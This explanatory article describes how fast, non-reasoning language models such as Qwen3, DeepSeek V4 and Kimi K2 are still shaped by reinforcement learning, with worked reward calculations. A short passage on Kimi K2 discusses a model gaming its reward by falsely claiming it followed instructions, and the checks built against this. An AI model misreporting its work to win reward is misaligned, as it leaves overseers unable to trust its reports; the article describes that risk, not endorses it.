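# Why non-reasoning and fast AI models are still trained with reinforcement learning

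## What does "non-reasoning" mean, and why is it mistaken for "no reinforcement learning"?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since late 2024, AI companies have sold such models in two styles. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, often at length, and the company usually hides or summarises that working. A non-reasoning model starts on the answer straight away, so it is quicker and costs less to run. Companies also market non-reasoning models as "non-thinking", "instant" or "chat" models.

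These names describe what a model writes, not how its developer trained it or whether that training included reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's own outputs receive scores and the high-scoring ones become more likely. Several well-documented non-reasoning products were trained with RL. Readers tend to guess that such models were trained without it because reasoning models were trained with it, but the use of RL in one kind of model doesn't imply its absence in the other.

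The mistake matters most to people who want a model that only predicts. Some researchers would like to get advice and forecasts from such a model because they think that, without training on reward, it would not have learned to favour answers that please people or pass a test. Users can mistake a commercial instant model for one of these because it replies at once and shows no deliberation, but its speed doesn't show whether its developer trained it with reward. If so, its answer to "will this policy work?" partly reflects what scored well in training.

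### From raw text to a product

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t, of

log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual token in view of the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the signal. What comes out is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, sums up as "knowledge without behavior". A base model can continue almost any document, but it may well continue a question with four more questions.

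Mid-training keeps this objective and changes the data. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as next-word prediction on high-quality, task-related text to prepare the model for RL. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a typical run uses 100 to 500 billion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and teaches habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. The main evidence that mid-training matters comes from a study called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced large reasoning gains on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose mid-training was dense with reasoning text, and failed on Meta's Llama models, which lacked it. After the researchers gave Llama two rounds of suitable mid-training, it caught up with Qwen in mathematics. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found a smaller effect,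 with the same RL run reaching only 4.3% more reward on a mid-trained model than on a counterpart that wasn't mid-trained. Both results suggest that the model learns some of what people credit to RL beforehand, through next-word prediction.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer replaces documents with pairs of a prompt and a good answer. The formula is the same as above, except that only the answer's tokens count. The model still learns to predict text it didn't write, and it learns to answer in the right format.

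Up to this point, nobody has scored anything the model wrote. In RL, the model writes an output o for a question, something assigns it a score r(o), and training pushes up the expected score, which is how *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states the objective. There is no longer a correct next token at each position. *What Broke & Why* stresses that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so the earlier stages have to train the model well enough that it sometimes produces good behaviour.

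The kinds of RL differ mainly in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict their choices and score the model's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it adjusts the weights directly from the preferred and rejected answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* classes DPO as a non-RL method, which is a fair description of the algorithm. But DPO still trains the model to give answers people approve of, so a model trained with DPO and no RL would not be a pure predictor either.

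In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing it with a known answer or by running unit tests on the code. RL on multi-step tool tasks extends this to whole episodes, in which the model searches, edits a file, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. The score depends on the outcome of the episode. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* mixed tool use and software repair with other checkable tasks across 14 environments, with 256 prompts per training step and 16 attempts per prompt. An attempt with malformed thinking tags scored zero, so the reward also depended on the format of the reasoning. Not every model goes through every stage, and developers who care mostly about checkable tasks often skip preference tuning.

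### One update by hand

The RL algorithm mentioned most often in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. As a simple example, suppose a model gives four answers to the question "What is 17 × 24?", and the correct answer is 408.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group average (0.5) | Effect of the update |
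|---|---|---|---|
| A: 408 | 1 | +0.5 | more likely |
| B: 398 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| C: 418 | 0 | −0.5 | less likely |
| D: 408 | 1 | +0.5 | more likely |

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 average 0.5, and each answer's credit is its reward minus that average. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here also 0.5, which gives credits of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens in A and D more likely and those in B and C less likely. The model should then produce 408 somewhat more often when asked the same question again.

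Some developers instead compare each answer with the average of the *others*. Answer A then earns 1 − 1/3 = +2/3 and answer B earns 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, so the directions stay the same. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every credit would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. This is why *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* kept only prompts on which some attempts succeed and some fail.

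This calculation does not require the outputs to contain reasoning. The four outputs above are three digits long, and the update works on them just as it would on four outputs of 2,000 tokens that end in the same digits. Training on the short outputs teaches a model to give the right answer immediately. With the longer outputs, the update would also strengthen whatever working came before the right answers, which is how RL can produce a reasoning model.

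### Two questions, four cells

How much a model writes before it answers is therefore a separate question from whether RL shaped its weights. The table classifies models by both. A hybrid model appears twice because the same weights offer both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode.

| | No RL in the training history | RL in the training history |
|---|---|---|
| **Few or no tokens before the answer** | A base model that simply continues a text; a model with SFT alone | An instant chat model; a hybrid model in non-thinking mode |
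| **Many tokens before the answer** | A base model with a step-by-step prompt | A dedicated reasoning model; a hybrid model in thinking mode |

Switching thinking off moves a hybrid model from the bottom row to the top, but no setting moves it into the left-hand column, because settings don't change the trained weights.

People forget the bottom-left cell. A base model whose prompt contains a few worked solutions tends to continue with another, so it reasons on the page without any RL training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this general kind of prompting to work from 2022, before RL-trained reasoning, although not all the models in that early work were base models. The Qwen base models in the OctoThinker result also corrected themselves before any RL began. Some trained reasoners are near this cell too. According to Hariri and colleagues,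 Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned through supervised training on curated examples of reasoning, and only the "plus" version added RL. It doesn't fit the cell neatly, because examples of reasoning can come from a model that was itself trained with RL.

The products in the table's top-right cell cause the confusion, and Ling-1T is a clear example. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, released this trillion-parameter model as a non-reasoning model. Yet DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Without “Thinking”* reports that the team fine-tuned it with its own RL algorithm, which treats whole sentences as the units to reward. (Kimi K2, which Ant Group compared with Ling-1T, is another non-reasoning model trained with RL.) Ling-1T also shows that the table's rows are not sharply separated. Over 40% of the data in the last part of its pretraining consisted of chains of thought, and it often works through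 a problem inside the answer. It scored 70.42% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set to minimum thinking. So "non-reasoning" means that a model has no separate reasoning phase, though it may still reason in its answer.

### How the label acquired its second meaning

Hardly anyone needed the word "non-reasoning" before September 2024. Models reasoned at length when a prompt told them to, for instance with "let's think step by step". Then OpenAI released o1 and, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" with teaching the model to use its chain of thought. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and showed other developers how to do the same. The gains were large enough that people came to associate reasoning with reinforcement learning (RL). *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*,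 DeepLearning.AI's review of 2025, puts o1-preview 43 percentage points ahead of its non-reasoning predecessor GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME problems and describes RL fine-tuning as the key.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a contrast to its reasoning models, in February 2025. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI called it "our last non-chain-of-thought model", and presents it as a product of the bigger-is-better approach to pretraining, which the industry was starting to look beyond. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* contrasts it with o1 by saying that it "doesn't think before it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. A reader of these accounts could easily conclude that there are two ways to build a model, RL and pretraining, and that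 every non-reasoning model is built the second way.

But GPT-4.5 does not fit that scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lists SFT and RLHF among the model's training methods and says they are similar to those used for GPT-4o. Chat models had been trained with RL from human preferences for years before o1 introduced the public to large-scale RL aimed at the chain of thought. At first, "non-reasoning" did suggest that a model had not had this newer kind of training, and in early 2025 that was often a reasonable inference. But taking the term to mean "no RL of any kind" overlooked RLHF.

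### What the label means in current use

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, says on its page *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* that the model "provides direct responses without extended chain-of-thought reasoning." This definition describes only the model's output. The page also warns that it covers the non-reasoning version and that a reasoning variant may exist, which suggests that the label doesn't record how DeepSeek trained the model. The company also uses the label to choose its test settings. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, non-reasoning models run at temperature 0 (always choosing the most likely token) with at most 16,384 tokens of output, while reasoning models normally run at 0.6 and may write as much as their developers allow. Sellers use the word in the same way. Google Cloud's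 *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.20 twice, once as "Reasoning" and once as "Non-reasoning", and describes the non-reasoning version as a non-thinking model.

A model's size is separate from whether it reasons, though product names blur the two. A "flash", "mini" or "lite" model is a smaller or cheaper member of a family. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Artificial Analysis applies the same definition of "non-reasoning" to the smaller model in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so the label is as necessary for a flash model as for a large one. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash both think at a medium level by default and return an error if a developer requests the minimal level.

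Many companies have replaced the on-off switch with a graded setting, reasoning effort, which guides how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists values from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, rejects "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, but they can in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort levels. Customers of these two companies who want no thinking increasingly have to use the cheaper tiers, which probably feeds the impression that a fast model is a different kind of thing. The name "fast mode" can also mislead, because OpenAI sells it as a speed option for GPT-6 Astra, which also rejects "none"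 and therefore always reasons.

The reasoning setting can greatly change how much a model writes and how well it scores, even though the model's training is the same. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its index of benchmarks on Gemini 3 Flash in 2025, the model wrote 160 million tokens and scored 71 with reasoning enabled, but wrote 7.4 million and scored 55 without it. Google does not let users turn thinking fully off in this model, so "without" presumably meant the minimal setting.

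## What changes inside a hybrid model when thinking is switched off?

Switching thinking off changes only the text that the model has to continue, and the weights stay the same. In Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in April 2025, the difference is a pair of tags with nothing between them. Qwen3 is a useful case because Alibaba published the weights, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stage by stage.

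### The empty think block

Before a chat model receives a question, software wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In thinking mode, Qwen3 starts its turn with a tag that opens a think block, writes its reasoning, closes the block with another tag and gives its answer. When a developer sets the option "enable_thinking" to false, the template supplies an empty think block that is already closed. Cho (2025) found in Qwen3's configuration file that the template adds an opening tag, a blank line, a closing tag and another blank line straight after the marker for the model's turn.

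| Part of the text, in order | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Question | User writes it | User writes it |
| Marker for the start of the model's turn | Software inserts it | Software inserts it |
| Opening think tag | Model writes it | Software inserts it |
| Contents of the think block | The model's reasoning | A blank line |
| Closing think tag | Model writes it | Software inserts it |
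| Answer | Model writes it | Model writes it |

In the right-hand column, the text already contains a finished think block when the model begins to write, and training has made the model likely to follow such a block with an answer.

Users can also type "/think" or "/no_think" in a message, and the model follows whichever came last. After "/no_think", the software inserts nothing, so the model writes the empty think block itself, as it learned to do from examples. The template option is stricter and, according to the Qwen team's documentation, completely prevents the model from generating thinking content. This applies only to the think block, and Qwen3 sometimes still reasons in its answer.

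### Four stages of post-training

Alibaba put its two flagship models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, through four stages of post-training. (It trained the six smaller models by distillation from these two.)

The cold start was supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that came with a verified answer or test cases. They used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove questions whose answers were hard to check. They also removed questions that this model could get right without step-by-step reasoning, to keep the new model from learning superficial guessing. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and the team discarded those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or signs of guesswork. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept this stage short, since the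 model only had to pick up the habit of reasoning at length, and left most of the improvement to RL.

Reasoning RL came next, using GRPO on 3,995 questions with automatically checkable answers. The questions had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still being learnable. On AIME 2024, the 235B model's score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. Qwen3 did not yet have a non-thinking mode at this stage.

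Alibaba added a non-thinking mode in the following stage, which it calls thinking mode fusion. This stage was also supervised fine-tuning, but it started from the RL-trained weights and mixed thinking and non-thinking examples. For the thinking examples, the RL-trained model answered the cold-start questions again and the team kept its good attempts. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other everyday requests, each with an empty think block before the answer. Alibaba does not disclose who or what wrote those answers. The fast mode therefore began as imitation, but the fine-tuning adjusted the RL-trained weights and did not reset them to their values before RL.

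The last stage was general RL on more than 20 tasks, including following instructions, using tools over many turns in a working environment, and answering open-ended questions in a helpful and engaging style. Some rewards came from fixed rules. Others came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the output with a reference answer, or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The model also earned reward for obeying "/think" and "/no_think". Scoring that task required outputs in non-thinking mode, so this round of RL must have included fast answers.

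Alibaba added the non-thinking mode to Qwen3's flagship models after one round of RL, then trained that mode with another round. Turning thinking off therefore doesn't return these models to a version without RL. The only versions without RL were the base model and the briefly trained cold-start model, and neither had a non-thinking mode.

### What general RL did to the fast answers

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B at the end of each of the last three stages. The table gives its non-thinking scores before and after general RL, with the final thinking scores for comparison.

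| Benchmark | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL | Change | Thinking, after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 57.1 | 59.8 | +2.7 | 74.9 |
| Arena-Hard (human preference) | 88.5 | 92.8 | +4.3 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 64.3 | 66.4 | +2.1 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.4 | 83.2 | +4.8 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 65.2 | 70.7 | +5.5 | 73.0 |
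| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 84.9 | 87.3 | +2.4 | 73.5 |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools) | 61.5 | 63.0 | +1.5 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse (tool calls over several steps) | 73.2 | 86.5 | +13.3 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.7 | 85.7 | −1.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.4 | 54.6 | +4.2 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 28.5 | 31.0 | +2.5 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 31.1 | 31.3 | +0.2 | 65.7 |

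Eleven of the twelve non-thinking scores rose, although the programming gain was too small to mean much, and general knowledge fell. The largest gain was in tool use, one of the skills the stage was meant to train. Another test, ThinkFollow, placed the two flags at random in long conversations to check whether the model switched modes correctly. The model's score rose from 88.7 to 98.9, so switching was somewhat unreliable after imitation alone, and RL largely fixed it.

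The slow mode's results were more mixed. Its ToolUse score rose from 70.4 to 85.5 during general RL, but its scores in math and programming fell. Its AIME score went from 83.8 after reasoning RL to 81.9 after fusion and 81.4 at the end, and its programming score went from 68.4 to 67.2 and then 65.7. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks made the model somewhat worse at difficult problems, a loss they accepted for the sake of versatility.

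The two non-thinking columns are good evidence about general RL, because they give the same model's scores before and after that stage. They don't show how much the earlier reasoning RL contributed to the fast answers. Measuring that would require applying the same fusion data to a model that had skipped reasoning RL, and Yang and colleagues report no such experiment. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 31.0 on AIME 2024, against 18.9 for the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is more than twice its size, but Alibaba had also changed the pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning RL either.

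The effect of turning thinking off depends heavily on the task. The 235B Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 drops from 81.5 to 24.7. Its IFEval score barely changes (83.4 with thinking, 83.2 without), and its Arena-Hard score is slightly higher without thinking, at 96.1 against 95.6. On RULER, which tests how well models handle long texts, all six Qwen3 models with reported results scored higher without thinking. Competition mathematics suffers because the model no longer has written working to build on. Following an instruction or answering in a style that people like seems to need much less written working.

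### A setting in between

Qwen3 also has a thinking budget, which lets a user limit how long the model reasons. When the reasoning reaches that limit, software stops it and inserts a first-person sentence saying that time is limited and ending "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". The software then closes the think block, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far.

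Qwen3 can answer from half-finished reasoning, although Alibaba never trained it to. Yang and colleagues attribute this ability to fusion, which taught the model to answer both after full reasoning and after none. They tested the 235B model with different thinking budgets on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, and its performance improved smoothly as the budget grew. A budget of zero would give the model almost the same text as non-thinking mode does. This is fairly strong evidence that the two modes are ends of one scale, and it would be hard to explain if the switch moved the user to a different model.

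Hybrid models still don't combine the two modes perfectly. Lin, Qwen's former technical lead, writes in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the team "did not get everything right". Lin thinks a successful merger needs a smooth range of reasoning effort, and that a poor one feels like two personalities stitched together. Lin blames the data more than the software. A good fast model is direct, brief and strict about format, while a good thinking model devotes tokens to hard problems and explores alternatives. If a developer mixes examples of the two carelessly, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the fast answers become less crisp and less reliable. This is consistent with the budget experiment, because the amount of reasoning can vary smoothly even though the style of the answers at each end comes from different examples.

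### Alibaba splits the modes

Alibaba gave up on the hybrid within three months. On 21 July 2025 it released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which has only a non-thinking mode, and four days later it released a Thinking-2507 counterpart. By 6 August it had released similar pairs at 30 billion and 4 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported that Alibaba had consulted its users and announced it would stop using hybrid thinking. According to ActuIA, the company expected better quality from training the two kinds of model separately. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that the benefits of a hybrid didn't justify the technical difficulty of training one. Lin adds a commercial motive, since many customers wanted cheap, predictable answers for bulk work and had little use for a thinking mode.

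An Instruct-2507 model does not produce even an empty think block, and it performs far better than the old non-thinking mode. Qwen's model card for the 4B version reports a score of 47.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 19.1 for the original 4B model with thinking off and 65.6 with thinking on. The new model therefore closed about three fifths of the gap without a separate reasoning phase. Its score was also nearly double the 24.7 of the original 235B model in non-thinking mode. On GPQA it scored 62.0, compared with 41.7 for the original 4B model with thinking off and 55.9 with thinking on.

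It would be easy to put this down to more RL, but Alibaba has not said what caused it. The clearest disclosure about the 2507 models is the Qwen team's post on Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an RL algorithm that it developed to replace GRPO. Both algorithms compare the model in training with the slightly older version that wrote the sampled answers, and both limit how far a single update can push the weights. GRPO makes the comparison separately for every token. GSPO makes it once for a whole answer y to a question x:

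s = (P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and training has made one of them 1.2 times as likely as before and the other 0.9 times. GRPO works with 1.2 and 0.9, while GSPO works with √(1.2 × 0.9), or about 1.04. The team found this much more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network and which had been prone to collapse in long GRPO runs.

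In the post, the team says it used GSPO in the large-scale RL training of the "latest Qwen3 models" and names Instruct among the models that benefited. This is direct evidence that Alibaba trained non-thinking models with RL even after separating them from the thinking ones. The evidence is weaker for the 4B model, which came out in August, after the team had published the method in July. The team gives no figure for how much RL added to any Instruct score. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, likewise reports an RL phase with GSPO for the 235B models but describes their training data and methods as undisclosed.

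The 4B model's jump may have other explanations. Alibaba distilled the original model and may have distilled the new one from a better teacher, or given it better examples to imitate. The new model may also write more of its working in the answer. Qwen's sample code for the 30B Instruct model allows up to 16,384 tokens of output, which leaves plenty of room for working but isn't evidence that the model uses that room.

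### Hybrids after Qwen3

Other developers went on building hybrids, not always in the same order. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, released A.X K1 in January 2026, a model with 519 billion parameters. As SK Telecom (2026), in *A.X K1 Technical Report*, explains, it fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained model, one on direct answers and the other on long reasoning, and then averaged their weights:

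θ = 0.8 · θ_think + 0.2 · θ_non-think.

The merged model tended to confuse the two modes and sometimes left a think tag unclosed. SK Telecom fixed this by fine-tuning the model further on data that paired the same prompt with both a reasoned and a direct response.

A.X K1 was trained with RL only after the merger, and that training covered both modes. Each instruction appeared in the training set twice, once with a control token for reasoning and once with a token for a concise answer. An output received +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, with a further −1 if it misused the think tags. Qwen3's fast mode, by contrast, inherited weights that reasoning RL had already altered. But both models were also trained with RL while thinking was switched off.

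Alibaba has since returned to hybrid models. The Qwen3.5 models again had an on-off switch, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models*. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, offers graded reasoning effort and an off setting in a single model. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) counts four grades besides "off", while oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists three, "xhigh", "high" (the default) and "low". This design is close to the single model with adjustable effort that Lin says the Qwen team had wanted at the start of 2025.

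## Are the fast answers themselves trained with reward?

Alibaba scored both fast and slow answers in the last round of RL for Qwen3. Other developers have rewarded fast answers more directly. DeepSeek gave the non-thinking mode of its V4 models its own RL settings. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with RL on a wide range of tasks and released it without a thinking mode, so the answers rewarded in training were the same kind that customers get.

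### Separate RL settings for each mode

The preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash offered three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how the company first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. Each specialist began as the base model, went through SFT on examples from its area and then went through RL with GRPO. (DeepSeek afterwards merged the specialists by distillation, so users get their Non-think answers from a student of these models.)

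DeepSeek also trained specialist models for different amounts of reasoning. "For each mode, we apply distinct length penalties and context windows during RL," the team writes. A length penalty lowers the reward as an output gets longer. A context window limits how much text the model can handle in one attempt, so an attempt that reaches the limit ends there even if it is unfinished.

DeepSeek wrote "each mode" straight after stating that there are three, so the plainer reading is that Non-think also had RL with a length penalty. The statement could concern only the two thinking modes, though, because the team goes on to say that these settings vary the length of the reasoning, and Non-think has no separate reasoning.

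Most of what DeepSeek discloses about Non-think concerns its format and use. A Non-think response starts with the tag that closes a think block, followed by the answer. DeepSeek describes these answers as "fast, intuitive responses based on habits or simple rules", and in the model card on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page it suggests the mode for routine tasks and low-risk decisions. The model can also call tools straight away in Non-think mode, and DeepSeek recommends the mode for agent programs that pass tool results to the model as user messages. V4 discards its earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives in an ordinary conversation, so thinking helps less in these programs.

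DeepSeek doesn't give the sizes of the length penalties or explain whether a penalty grows with every token or starts at some threshold. It doesn't list the tasks on which it trained Non-think or say what counted as success. More than ten specialists taught the final model, but DeepSeek doesn't break that number down by mode, so it's unclear whether every area had a Non-think specialist. It also doesn't give the context windows used in training. The figures of 8K, 128K and 384K tokens are the limits it set for Non-think, High and Max when it tested the finished models on knowledge and reasoning. DeepSeek does say that Max was trained with longer contexts and lighter length penalties than High, so Non-think probably had the shortest window and the heaviest penalty, but that is a guess.

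Training can also push a model towards short answers by accident. DeepSeek's computing cluster sometimes interrupts a job while the model is still writing. If the software discarded unfinished answers and restarted them, short answers would be more likely to finish and receive a score, and the model would gradually start writing shorter answers. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped.

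### How a length penalty picks the winner

Since DeepSeek hasn't published its formula, the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has to write a small program, and the developer runs ten unit tests on each attempt. The reward is the share of tests passed minus a fixed price for every token:

R = (tests passed / 10) − λ × (number of tokens).

The table gives the rewards of three candidate answers under a weak length penalty λ and under one ten times as strong.

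| Answer | Tokens | Tests passed | Reward, weak penalty (λ = 0.0001) | Reward, strong penalty (λ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 of 10 | 0.596 | 0.56 |
| B | 200 | 9 of 10 | 0.88 | **0.70** |
| C | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | **0.90** | 0.00 |

With the weak penalty, the complete answer C scores highest by a narrow margin. With the strong penalty, B scores highest, although it fails a test. B overtakes C when λ rises above 0.000125, where the penalty for C's extra 800 tokens equals the 0.1 reward for passing its extra test. Above λ = 0.001875, even A scores higher than B.

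Under the strong penalty, the group's average is 0.42, so before any further scaling GRPO gives A a credit of +0.14, B +0.28 and C −0.42. The update makes C, the only fully correct program, less likely and makes a program that fails four tests more likely. A developer might accept that in a mode meant for quick, low-risk questions.

A length penalty also lets the model learn from a group in which every answer is correct, because the shorter answers get positive credit and the longer ones get negative credit. RL can therefore produce short answers with no visible deliberation.

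In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), RL with a length penalty halved the tokens that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. The savings were larger on easier problems, so the model had not simply learned to stop at a fixed length. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, it wrote up to 65% fewer tokens and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. On the harder MATH500 it saved up to 37% and lost 2.2 points, and on the competition problems of AIME 2024 it saved 16% and lost 3.3 points. The experiment doesn't show how the penalty affects answers that have no reasoning before them, but the method requires changing only a few lines in a standard RL program.

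### What later V4 releases call the fast mode

DeepSeek renamed V4-Pro's modes when the model left preview in August 2026. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs language models, lists Non-think, Think High and Think Max for the preview and low, high and max for the August version. DeepSeek's announcement (2026) offers low for simple tasks, high for daily agent work and max for complex tasks.

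DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a page of developer documentation, lists "none" beside the three levels, and only "none" turns thinking off, so "low" is not a new name for Non-think. The names also don't reliably describe what the model does. Until an update that DeepSeek planned for early August, V4-Pro treated a request for low effort as a request for high.

V4.1 Flash replaced the tiers with a number from 1 to 100, and "none" still turns reasoning off. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a request for low effort sets the number to 25 when someone runs the published weights, but to 50 on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek has described its RL settings only for the preview models, and the new names don't show whether the company kept those settings.

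### Kimi K2, a model with no thinking mode

Kimi K2 shows more clearly how a developer trains fast answers with reward, because Moonshot disclosed much more. The company released the model in July 2025 as a base model and as K2-Instruct, the finished product. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot's Kimi Team describes the training in *Kimi K2* (2025).

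SFT came first, and its tool-use examples were already selected for success. To create them, the team gathered more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. Language models then played the user and the agent, a simulator stood in for the tools, and a judge model kept only the attempts that met the criteria for the task. K2 learned by imitating those attempts, before any of its own outputs were scored.

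During RL, K2 generated its own outputs and received rewards for them. For many tasks, a program or a trained judge could check the result.

| Kind of task | What K2 had to do | What decided the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Answer questions with known answers | The known answer |
| Logic | Solve puzzles such as Sudoku and Morse code, or reason across several tables | The known solution |
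| Competition programming | Write a program that solves a set problem | The problem's own checker or unit tests |
| Software repair | Resolve issues taken from projects on GitHub | Unit tests run on the repaired code |
| Complex instructions | Obey several constraints, for example on length and style | A program where possible, otherwise a judge model |
| Faithfulness | Make only claims that the supplied context supports | A judge model that looks for unsupported sentences |
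| Safety | Resist prompts designed to draw out harmful answers | A judge model with a pass-or-fail verdict |

The software repairs needed the most infrastructure. K2 ran code in sandboxes, environments isolated from everything outside, and the training system could run more than 10,000 of them at once. Some tasks took many turns, and if one episode ran too long, the system paused it and resumed it in the next round of training so that the others didn't have to wait.

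For mathematics, science and logic, the team tested how often the model from the SFT stage could solve each problem and kept those of moderate difficulty. For instruction following, it added a check for false claims of having followed the instructions. The team evidently expected K2 to find such shortcuts. A model can learn them without a thinking mode, because a false report of success that the judge accepts earns the same reward as an honest one.

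### Rewards from the model's own judgement

No program can check whether a short story is good, so for creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own work. It wrote several answers to a request and then, as a critic, compared them in pairs. Moonshot gave the critic some rubrics that stated the assistant's core values, some that were meant to block known ways of gaming the score, and some that human annotators had prepared for particular kinds of request.

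A critic of this kind could drift, since the same model writes and grades the answers. To guard against this, the Kimi Team used preference datasets during SFT to teach K2 to judge answers, then kept updating the critic during RL with results from the checkable tasks. The team hoped that a critic trained to recognise correct mathematics and working code would also judge essays more soundly.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, this arrangement needs no separate reward model, but human preferences still shape the reward through the preference data and the rubrics. K2's conversational style therefore partly reflects the answers its critic rated highly, and its instant replies are not neutral continuations of the prompt. DeepSeek uses a similar method in V4, where the model itself grades answers to tasks that are hard to verify, and RL trains both its grading and its answers.

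### The training objective

The Kimi Team took its RL algorithm from an earlier model, Kimi K1.5. For each task, K2 writes several answers, and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E [ (1/K) Σᵢ ( r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) ) )² ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | K2's weights |
| x | One task |
| E | The average over all tasks in the training set |
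| K | The number of answers K2 writes for each task |
| yᵢ | One of those answers, with i running from 1 to K |
| r(x, yᵢ) | The reward for that answer |
| r̄(x) | The average reward of the K answers |
| π_old(yᵢ \| x) | The probability that the previous version of the model gave to the answer |
| π_θ(yᵢ \| x) | The probability that the version in training gives to it |
| τ | A positive number that restrains how far the model moves |

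The difference r − r̄ is the same kind of credit that GRPO computes before it divides by the standard deviation. The rest of the formula converts that credit into a target. The squared term for an answer is zero when

π_θ(yᵢ | x) = π_old(yᵢ | x) × e^((r − r̄)/τ).

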